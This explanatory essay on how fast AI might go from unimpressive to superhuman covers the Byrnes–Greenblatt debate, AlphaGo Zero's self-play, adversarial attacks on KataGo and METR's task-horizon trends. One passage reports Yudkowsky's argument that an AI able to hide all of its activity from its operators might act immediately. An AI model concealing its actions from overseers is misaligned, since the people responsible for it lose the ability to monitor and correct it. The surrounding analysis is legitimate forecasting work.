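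Byrnes thinks imitation would interfere with understanding. If a module in a person's brain made them repeat whatever they had heard in similar situations, he would expect them to understand less. He also doubts that developers of language models could borrow much from the brain apart from the cortex's own method, since they already know about the brain's other useful methods, such as learning from rewards. Greenblatt replied that developers only need to find some way to use human data, whether or not the brain could use it.

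Byrnes also compared language models to the Go programs that came fairly close to the best humans before AlphaGo. Greenblatt noticed that this comparison suits his own view better. It implies that language models will take over a substantial share of human work before a new paradigm passes the best humans, and that the new paradigm will use vast computing resources to pass them. That world would be very different from the one in the basement scenario.

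#### Large clusters and slow gains in efficiency

Greenblatt expects researchers to reach each level of ability on much larger machines first, even if a gaming card is eventually enough. He thinks someone will use a big cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, and that this will happen more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

Byrnes also identifies a limit on the speed of progress. The first version might need a thousand times as much compute as a human lifetime to match top experts, and making the method as efficient as the brain would take a while. At a thousand times the commenter's figure for a human lifetime, that first version would need 3 × 10²⁶ operations, fifteen times as many as GPT-4's training run.

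The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halves about every eight months. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement takes between six and seven years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a central estimate of about 20-fold a year, which would shorten that to 2.3 years. Its 80% interval runs from 2-fold a year, at which the improvement would take ten years, to 200-fold a year, at which it would take about sixteen months.

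Byrnes doesn't think these rates would apply. In July 2026 he added a note to his post that points to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), where he argues that the supposed long series of algorithmic gains in language models is partly an illusion. He expects a brain-like method to improve faster because it wouldn't depend on huge training datasets and because researchers could test changes cheaply. If Greenblatt is right that the first version would need a large cluster, the second advantage would be smaller because experiments would be slow and expensive.

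A superintelligence also doesn't have to be as efficient as a brain. If a company already has enough chips to run an inefficient version at superhuman level, the gap can close years before the method can run on a gaming graphics card. Greenblatt accepts that developers could scale up quickly if the data centres built for language models still existed. His objection is therefore stronger against Byrnes's claim that a small group could build superintelligence on little hardware than against his claim that the gap would last two years or less.

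Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance to a strict version of the basement scenario. In this version, a small team with the equivalent of fewer than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in less than two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He thought the massive investment in AI was evidence for gradual over sudden progress by about two to one, because the view that progress would be sudden hadn't predicted it. But he also gave a 10% chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, there will be a sudden jump worth at least two years of normal progress.

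He forecast that takeoff would last between six months and a few years, depending on what one counts, with some chance of about a decade. That overlaps with Byrnes's range of zero to two years. They disagree much more about how many people and chips it would take to cross the gap, and about how strange the world would already be when takeoff began.

### The premise that matters most

Byrnes's conclusion depends mainly on the claim that few difficult ideas remain once the method produces impressive results. The cortex is good evidence that a general learning method is possible, but it doesn't show how many difficult ideas would remain after the first impressive result. If the method needs little compute, experiments would be faster. Whether language models have a ceiling affects which paradigm reaches superintelligence first, but has little bearing on how long a different paradigm would take.

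Byrnes's best support for a gap of two years or less is his argument that an AI must overcome the same obstacles to do useful work as to become superintelligent. This seems plausible for learning an unfamiliar subject without help, which an AI would need to do in both cases. It is less convincing for cost and reliability, since a slow, expensive AI that makes frequent mistakes could be obviously important and still far from superhuman.

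Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years is, as he says, a guess. The two-year limit could hold even if the estimate is far too low. If the work took 3,000 person-years, 1,500 researchers could in principle finish it in two years, and a method that clearly led to AGI would attract at least that many. Research can't be divided that neatly, especially when one discovery depends on another. Still, the two-year limit is more likely to be right than the claim that a handful of people could do the work.

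### The ceiling on language models

In 2025 Byrnes wrote that language models would never reach superintelligence, whatever data or further training developers added. He didn't argue for this in the post, and said that people would probably find out quite soon whether he was right. One of his tests for AGI was whether an AI could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He expected language models to stay in the same category as programming tools and Google, and never to become independent researchers.

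Byrnes used to say that language models would "plateau". In an interview in February 2026, he said that this had never been the right term, because it implies that they stop improving in every respect. Chess programs, for example, are still getting better at chess. He also said that language models could already do more than he would have guessed.

Byrnes still believed that language models would never do some things as well as people, above all build new ideas on other new ideas for years. He imagined sealing millions of them in a box for thousands of years with no new training data, and doubted that they would develop science and technology on their own, as humanity did. A language model can work with a new idea while the idea is in its context window, the limited amount of text it can consider at once. But he thought it would have to keep changing its weights, the numbers that store what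 it has learned, to build a whole field, and he expected that a model that trained on its own conclusions would lock in its mistakes and get worse. He still thought the next paradigm would go from obscurity to superintelligence in a year or two, or less.

Language models have improved quickly since then. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, drove the acceleration. Much of their ability comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Byrnes had listed this kind of training among the additions that would not be enough.

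Mathematics is a harder test of originality. According to *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old geometry problem, in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI had solved the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known polynomial problem. These results go far beyond what a programming tool or a search engine does, so Byrnes's prediction about the role of language models looks wrong.

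Byrnes's narrower claim has not been refuted. He argued in the summer of 2026 that mathematicians could understand such results with concepts they already had, and that AI had not built a whole new body of knowledge like modern number theory. That is true of a single proof, however brilliant. But his prediction has become much harder to test, because nobody can isolate language models for a thousand years to see what they develop.

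If Byrnes is wrong and language models become superintelligent first, the gap for a later paradigm will hardly matter. Language models could also fall short of superintelligence but still discover the missing method. Byrnes considered this unlikely in 2025 and said he wasn't sure he would care, because his concern was what would happen afterward. It seems more likely now. A large supply of capable AI researchers would probably shorten the gap further, though AI would already have changed the world a great deal by the time the method arrived.

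### How much warning there would be

In Byrnes's scenario, the public would get almost no warning. Two years or less before superintelligence, the decisive method would still be obscure and worse than language models at nearly everything. He doubts its developers would release it as a product. Training would be cheap, so they wouldn't need revenue from customers to buy more chips, and their engineers' time would be better used improving the system than selling it. Unlike in Christiano's slow takeoff, world output wouldn't double over four years beforehand.

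Better language models wouldn't be a warning sign either. In the interview, Byrnes agreed with a comparison that likened language models to aeroplanes and the next paradigm to a rocket. Inventing a heat-resistant tile is progress towards a rocket but does nothing for aeroplanes. Similarly, people who judge new ideas by whether they improve language models could dismiss the most important ones.

Byrnes thinks government monitoring of the largest data centres would help only slightly, because once the method was public, tens of thousands of groups around the world might be able to use it. He considers the early work almost impossible to regulate, since it would consist of toy models and freely available papers. Secrecy would slow the spread of the method but would also prevent outsiders from assessing the risk. Tests might miss a dangerous ability, because an AI that keeps learning could fail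 a test and work out the answer later.

Byrnes therefore wants researchers to solve the main safety problems before the method looks relevant at all. He thinks they can start by studying the brain, and in 2025 he guessed that they had 5 to 25 years.

Greenblatt's account leaves more time to react. A large cluster would have been automating much of AI research for more than a year before a gaming card was enough to train a superintelligence. The company that owned the cluster would know first, and the public would find out only if the company told them or the effects became too large to hide.

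## Chess, Go and other games

Games are the best-documented cases of AI going from beginner to superhuman level, because players have ratings and every match has a result. In October 2020, AI Impacts published estimates of how long AI took to cross the human range, which runs from a beginner's performance at a task to the best human's. For comparison, it included ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs for testing image recognition.

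| Task | AI passes beginners | AI reaches the top of the human range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 years |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years |
| Draughts | about 1956, by 1961 at the latest | 1994 | about 38 years, at least 33 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 years |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

### Where the dates come from

The end date for Go is fairly certain. In May 2017, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI lab DeepMind, beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. A short match doesn't prove which side is stronger, but by October DeepMind had a version that beat its predecessor in 89 of 100 games. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, reasoned that if the old version could beat Ke Jie in more than 11% of games, the new one would beat him more than half the time. The start date is much less certain.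 The first Go program dates from 1968, and Grace didn't know how well it played. Early programs rarely entered human tournaments, so they had no ratings, and she relied on informed guesses from a Go programmer and a Go wiki.

Chess programs took between 30 and 49 years to go from beginner level to beating the best humans, depending on which milestones one picks. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its start date, 1957, from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave a program from that year a beginner's rating of about 800 without citing a source. Internet Chess Club (2025) says programs first beat human beginners in 1967. The best-known end date is 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. AI Impacts chose 2006 because a program's rating (2902) first passed the highest human rating (2851) that year.

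Better records begin in 1984, when the top program on the Swedish rating list had 1631 points, slightly more than an average player. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a program on an ordinary PC had passed human level by 2005. The well-documented part of the progress therefore took about 21 years, not counting the time programs spent at beginner level.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) took most of its dates from Wikipedia and found that the articles disagreed. The crossing starts with a program by Arthur Samuel that IBM showed on television in 1956, and ends with Chinook, which became champion in 1994 when Marion Tinsley withdrew because of illness after they had drawn six games.

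*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) bases its start date on private conversations with people who write programs to play the video game. It sets the end date at the point when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a player who finished about 13th in that year's championship standings. That is a high professional level but not clearly a superhuman one, and the comparison depends on how fast the program is allowed to issue commands.

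AI crossed the human performance range fastest on ImageNet, which also has the least data on human performance. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases its beginner level on five people with a median score of 81%, and its expert level on one trained annotator with an error rate of 5.1%. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the same 5.1% as average human performance, sets beginner level at about twice that error rate and superhuman level at half of it, and gets a crossing time of four years, from 2013 to 2017. Neither paper's crossing time includes the 14 years or more that image recognition programs needed to reach beginner level.

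Correcting for these weaknesses could not reduce the time AI took to cross the human range in board games to a few years. The crossings may have taken so long because the human range is wide. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 finding that the best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the worst, though all were skilled enough to work there.

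Faster computers account for only part of the progress. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares old and new versions of one leading chess program by playing them against each other with different amounts of thinking time, and attributes 30–50% of the improvement to hardware and the rest to better software. The experiment covers roughly the last decade of computer chess, when programs were already superhuman, so it is only weak evidence about the earlier period.

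### Four ways to play Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. Early programmers wrote rules for judging a position, as they did in chess, where counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead. This worked badly in Go because, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on programs that learn games by trial and error, nobody found rules of thumb that captured the game well enough.

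A better method, Monte Carlo tree search, arrived in 2006. It doesn't need a good rule for judging positions, because the program plays out many partly random games from the current position and counts who wins. The program then spends more of its simulations on the moves that have done well so far. Programs using this method reached strong amateur level and were still there nine years later, when Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* placed two of the best, Crazy Stone and Zen, in the high amateur range.

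AlphaGo combined this search with two neural networks, one that suggested promising moves and one that estimated who would win. The move-suggesting network had first learned to predict human experts' moves. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

In October 2017, Silver and Hassabis announced in *AlphaGo Zero* a version of AlphaGo trained without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, gives the full account and compares the versions by Elo rating, a scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

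| Program | Learned from | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (October 2015) | human games, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (March 2016) | human games, then self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | human games, then self-play with the newer method | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | self-play only | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | self-play only | 3,055 |

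### How self-play works

AlphaGo Zero has a single network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move, p, and a forecast of the winner, v. Its weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows a line of play, favouring moves that have scored well so far, with a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried. The network evaluates the position at the end of the line, and the program uses that evaluation to update the scores of the moves that led there. The program then converts the number of visits to each move into a new set of probabilities, π. These are usually much better than the network's initial probabilities because they account for what might happen next.

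The program plays both sides until the game ends and records the result, z, as +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce this quantity:

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong winner. The second is large when its move probabilities differ from those the search produced. The third keeps the weights small so that the network doesn't just memorise its games. After training, the network's move probabilities are closer to what the search would have produced, and a search that starts from better probabilities finds even better moves. The network therefore always trains on moves somewhat stronger than those it would choose without search.

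Three hours into training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. After 19 hours it was using basic strategies for securing territory and keeping groups of stones alive. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months, and after 72 hours and 4.9 million games it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. A second run with a larger network lasted 40 days and 29 million games, and produced the version rated 5,185.

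Two months after that announcement, Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied nearly the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). Their program, AlphaZero, passed Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and Elmo, the champion shogi program, after less than two. In Go, it passed AlphaGo Lee after eight hours.

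These times are short partly because DeepMind used so much hardware. About 5,000 of Google's AI chips generated the training games, so the four hours for chess amount to 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip.

### Decades, months or days

The length of the gap depends heavily on what one measures. The field of computer Go took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level, while AlphaGo Zero went from beginner play to surpassing AlphaGo Lee in 33 hours. The longer figure includes decades of work on methods that DeepMind didn't need, but the training run also depended on earlier research that the 33 hours don't count.

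For neural networks with search, the gap Byrnes estimates would start in October 2015, when AlphaGo became the first program of this kind to beat a professional, Fan Hui. By January 2017, fifteen months later, AlphaGo Master had beaten the strongest professionals 60–0 in online games. The AlphaGo Zero paper lists seventeen authors. If all of them had worked full-time for those fifteen months, the total would be about 21 person-years, within Byrnes's guess of 0 to 30. The author list is only a rough guide to the labour, since it omits the engineers who built the chips and software the team relied on.

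In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took this history as support for fast takeoff. In about two years, one lab took Go programs from never having beaten a professional to being far better than any of them, and its final design was simpler than its first. People did the research, so the speed didn't depend on recursive self-improvement.

The gap is much longer if it is measured from when self-play first worked. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, had reached master level by 1994, largely by playing against itself. Researchers also tried self-play on Go in the 1990s, but Silver and colleagues describe the results as weak amateur play. Self-play therefore took 23 years to get from master-level backgammon to superhuman Go. In chess, programs that learned how to judge positions reached master level around 2000 but did not pass the best hand-built programs until 2017.

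Much of what changed in the meantime came from outside games. AlphaGo Zero used a residual network, a design that lets signals skip layers, which makes very deep networks easier to train. The design came from image recognition, where a residual network outperformed the trained ImageNet annotator in 2015. When Silver and colleagues compared designs, switching to a residual network added more than 600 Elo points, and merging AlphaGo's two networks into one added about 600 more. Two changes that are easy to describe added about 1,200 points in total, which fits Byrnes's view that a few key ideas can matter enormously. But the residual network was available only because other researchers had spent years on image recognition.

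AlphaZero also shows how a method can spread from one domain to others. *Learning to Play* calls it the first program to show that a general approach to these games could also be a strong one. Once the method worked in Go, extending it to chess and shogi took hours of training and hardly any redesign. However, DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, whereas Byrnes expects a single brain-like AI to learn any subject.

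### How much compute a step in skill took

*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (Greenblatt, 2025) uses the AlphaGo Zero results to make a rough estimate of how much extra compute it takes to cross the human range. Greenblatt measures skill in standard deviations. If ability follows a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above average is better than 84% of players, and someone two above is better than 98%.

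Greenblatt read two Elo ratings off the training curve for the three-day run, about 2,400 after 15 hours and about 4,000 after 40. He took 2,400 to be roughly the level of the thousandth-best human and 4,000 to be somewhat above the best. If 100,000 people play Go seriously, the thousandth-best is about 2.3 standard deviations above the average and the best about 4.3. That is a gap of about two standard deviations, close to the 1.9 Greenblatt used.

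Compute grows in proportion to training time, so it increased by a factor of 2.7 between hour 15 and hour 40, or 0.43 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. Dividing 1.9 standard deviations by 0.43 gives about 4.5 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. Greenblatt lowered this to between 2 and 4. Comparing moments within one run can make progress look too fast, and the larger network in the 40-day run seems to have needed more compute to reach the same two ratings.

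The upper rating of 4,000 at hour 40 is plausible, since AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee, rated 3,739, after 36 hours. The World Economic Forum (2017) put Ke Jie, the best human player, at about 3,700. A 300-point lead would mean winning about 85% of games against him.

The lower rating is harder to check, because Silver and colleagues don't state a number for hour 15. AlphaGo Fan, rated 3,144, was only at a low professional level, and 2,400 is more than 700 points below that. If a player at that level ranks well below the thousandth-best human, AlphaGo Zero covered more of the human range between the two points than Greenblatt assumed. The scale also has few human reference points. Silver and colleagues tied it to human play through the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, because ratings from programs that play each other tend to be unrealistically high. In the games behind the training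 curve, the programs also had only 0.4 seconds a move, far less than a professional gets.

Greenblatt's range of 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute can also be used to estimate how much more compute it takes to go from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman program. Suppose the player is two standard deviations above the average and the program is seven above, well beyond the best human. Covering those five standard deviations takes 10^(5/4), or about 18, times as much compute at the faster rate and 10^(5/2), or about 320, times as much at the slower one. If the distance is six standard deviations, the figures are 32 and 1,000. A reasonable middle range is something like 30 to 300 times.

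At Davidson's growth rate of half an order of magnitude a year, a field would need three to five years to increase its largest training runs by that much. A developer that already owned the chips could make the same increase in one long run.

This estimate includes the program's search during play. Greenblatt thinks that without search, ten times as much compute might add only about one standard deviation, in which case five standard deviations would take 100,000 times as much compute, or ten years at Davidson's rate. AlphaGo Zero's network on its own was rated 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan, and search added more than 2,000 points. An AI that can't usefully check its ideas by looking ahead might therefore improve much more slowly.

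### Superhuman programs with strange weaknesses

Nearly six years after AlphaGo Master's online victories, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) found that superhuman Go programs could lose badly. The researchers trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which also learns by self-play. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

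The first opponent that Wang and colleagues trained won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. This worked only when KataGo played with little or no search. Wang and colleagues then blocked the trick with a simple rule and repeated the training. The new opponent exploited a different weakness by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo failed to protect in time. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions for each move.

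An opponent that beat a superhuman Go program was itself bad at Go, and amateurs could beat it. Human experts learned its strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs consistently, without help from a computer. Extra training against the attack didn't remove the programs' underlying weakness.

The 2017 date for superhuman Go therefore holds for ordinary play, but not for play against someone who knows the program's weaknesses. If "superhuman" meant that no person had a reliable way to win, the top Go programs still weren't superhuman in 2022, and the crossing would be at least five years longer. KataGo was at a disadvantage because its network stayed fixed however often it lost. A professional who fell for the same trick twice would probably start to watch for it, and an AI that kept learning might too. But the result shows that a program can be far better than any human on average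 and still make mistakes a beginner would notice, and that millions of games of self-play may not reveal them.

### Why games may mislead

Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero perfect knowledge of the rules. The program used them to work out the position after any sequence of moves, to tell when a game was over and to score it. It could therefore try out bad ideas with almost no penalty, and its practice games were exactly like the real ones. It played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years.

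Most work has no such simulator. A drug trial takes years, and nobody can replay it from the middle with one decision changed. Even other games can need different methods. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues say their approach applies most directly to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both players can see everything. Poker hides the opponent's cards, and the program that became unbeatable at one form of it in 2015 used a different method. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* counts 18 years between the first better-than-average poker program and that one.

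Go was an especially convenient case, because its board is a grid like the pixels of an image and its rules are the same everywhere on it. But AlphaZero learned chess and shogi just as quickly, even though they lack some of these conveniences.

A clear winner is harder to do without, because self-play needs a result to learn from. Some tasks outside games have results that are nearly as clear. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program's tests, and developers now train language models on these results. But someone who founds a company or chooses a research direction may wait years for the result, and people may still disagree about whether it was the right choice.

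## Language models from GPT-2 to 2026

Language models are the best test so far of the gradualist view, which holds that powerful AI will arrive in a world that slightly weaker AI has already changed. They are a good test because they have improved while several rich companies competed for customers, whereas Go programs improved mostly inside a few labs that weren't trying to sell them.

### Why a weaker version should come first

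Christiano's case for gradual progress starts from competition. Suppose an AI system could make the world economy grow by 100% a year. Many companies would have been trying to build one, and one of them could probably have built a somewhat worse version earlier, good enough for 50% growth. That version would also be hugely profitable, so somebody would have built it. The same reasoning applies to the version before that, and so on back to ordinary software. In 2018, Christiano guessed that the 50% system would come years before the 100% system, rather than months or decades.

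The argument fails if competition is so weak that companies don't make easy improvements. It also fails if a slightly worse system is nearly useless, which was Yudkowsky's main objection when he debated the subject with Christiano in 2021.

### The 2021 exchange

Yudkowsky accepted that a weaker version nearly always exists, but thought it often has almost no effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but the prototypes didn't fly at a fifth of the speed. He asked which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, and which cryptocurrency handled a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions a year before Bitcoin. AlphaGo added little to existing AI technology but broke the trend in Go.

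He also argued that small differences in ability can lead to large differences in behaviour. An AI that could hide 95% of its activity from its operators would have good reason to do nothing suspicious, but one that could hide everything might act immediately, even if it appeared only hours later.

Yudkowsky described the large networks of the time as shallow but very broad, because they learned simple patterns from enormous amounts of data. He thought developers could still come across something deeper, like whatever separates people from chimpanzees, before the shallow systems got past regulators and changed the economy. But he conceded that these networks might follow a path somewhat closer to the one Christiano expected, as long as developers did little except make them bigger.

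In a later discussion with Byrnes, Christiano proposed revenue as an early test. He supposed that people who expect a fast takeoff should have little idea how much general AI systems will earn before it happens. They might spread their guesses evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10 million to $10 trillion a year, a range of six factors of ten. Christiano estimated that revenue would be about $1 billion in 2023, which meant that two of the six had passed without a takeoff. This had a two-thirds chance under the fast view and was almost certain under the gradual view, so the evidence favoured gradual progress by three to two. At $10 billion a year, a rate OpenAI alone reached in 2025, the ratio becomes two to one.

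Byrnes rejected the test because he didn't think language models were early versions of AGI. He argued that a belief in fast takeoff doesn't predict what other software will earn. Translation alone was a $60 billion industry, so nobody should have expected AI revenue to stop below $1 billion. Christiano answered that if these systems transformed the world before AGI arrived, the takeoff would be slow whatever people called them. His test therefore becomes more informative as revenue approaches the trillions.

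### From GPT-2 to agents

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on text from about eight million web pages. It could write a few plausible paragraphs, but its writing soon became incoherent. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion weights, and could often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. GPT-4, in 2023, could pass many professional exams and write useful code.

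The main change between these models was scale. Training took roughly 2 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, an increase of about 10,000-fold in four years. Researchers at OpenAI had found in 2020 that a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as its size, data and compute increase, which gave companies a reason to pay for larger training runs. In 2022, DeepMind found that developers had been training models on too little text for their size. Its Chinchilla model outperformed a model four times as large that had used about the same compute, because Chinchilla had trained on far more text.

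Later gains have come increasingly from what developers do after this first stage of training, including the methods behind reasoning models. Developers also turned the models into agents by putting them inside programs that give them tools, such as a command line, and feed back the results. An agent can write code, run it, read the error message and try again, so a single mistake no longer has to ruin the whole job.

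Larger training runs mostly didn't produce sudden jumps in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls thinking it reasonably plausible that by August agents would complete eight-hour programming tasks half the time. GPT-5 reached that success rate on tasks of a little over two hours. Several companies had by then trained models with much more compute than GPT-4 and greatly expanded the later stages of training, but Greenblatt saw no very large jumps. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate.

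### Measuring AI by the length of a task

The eight-hour figure comes from a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. The horizon is not how long the AI works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

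To measure a horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. If b is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the agent succeeds at half-hour tasks 80% of the time, so its 80% horizon is half an hour.

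Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from a couple of seconds for GPT-2. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised the measure, expanding the set from 170 tasks to 228 and doubling the number that take people eight hours or more. The revision hardly changed the seven-month estimate for the whole period, but it cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

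| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

Some of the apparent acceleration came from the change in tasks, which lowered estimates for old models and raised them for new ones. But newer models also beat forecasts. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecasts much too conservative.

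By then, few of the test tasks were still too hard for the agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the January 2026 tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, that horizon is at the top of the range Cotra thought likely, although the two sets of tasks aren't strictly comparable.

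A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year, compared with about threefold at the old rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January revision, had already estimated a tenfold rate. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a large share of their compute on the newer kinds of training and could no longer expand them so quickly. The November figures show no slowdown yet. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025.

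A working year is about 50 times as long as a working week, which is 5.6 doublings. If the trend continued, AI would go from week-long to year-long tasks in about 20 months at the recent rate, or a little over three years at the old one. Such an AI could complete year-long programming projects about half the time if they were clearly specified, but it wouldn't necessarily be superintelligent.

### What the measure leaves out

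The trend is more reliable than the horizons. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January set, and estimated the times for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The trend could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because it would then have underestimated how long those tasks take. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

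METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with complete instructions and results that a computer can score. The people who set the human times knew nothing about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who knows the code might need much less time. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their success rate drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

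Judgement is harder to test, and models are weaker at it. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI and had its own researchers rate the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated the best recent models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Epoch AI likewise gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

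The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the trend is badly misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal research tasks. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's agents reached 80% reliability only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes.

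This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. Naam estimated the METR figure from a different index of ability. The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If 15% of the tasks researchers give an agent are impossible, perhaps because a file is missing, the agent must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With b equal to 1 in the formula above, that alone cuts the 80% horizon to a quarter. But a factor of 33 would require a much higher share of impossible tasks, so most of the gap probably reflects the difference between tidy tasks and real work.

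AI tools have nonetheless started to speed up real work. In early 2025, METR found that they slowed down experienced open-source developers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up in which newer tools made developers materially faster. METR could no longer measure the effect properly, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

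### How the two predictions have done

Christiano was right about how the technology would develop. Every important language model had a weaker predecessor that people had already used or studied, and from GPT-3 onward companies sold the weaker versions. GPT-3, GPT-4 and today's agents each widened the range of useful work that models could do, and ability rose steadily enough to forecast a year ahead with modest errors.

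Models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, but some researchers also test them without it, and GPT-6 Astra's results on those tests may be an exception. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates the model's horizon without written reasoning at 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had predicted, using data up to April 2026, that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 by the end of the decade. If the estimate holds up, a single model gained two years or more on the trend in this one ability, though it is close to the overall trend on ordinary tasks.

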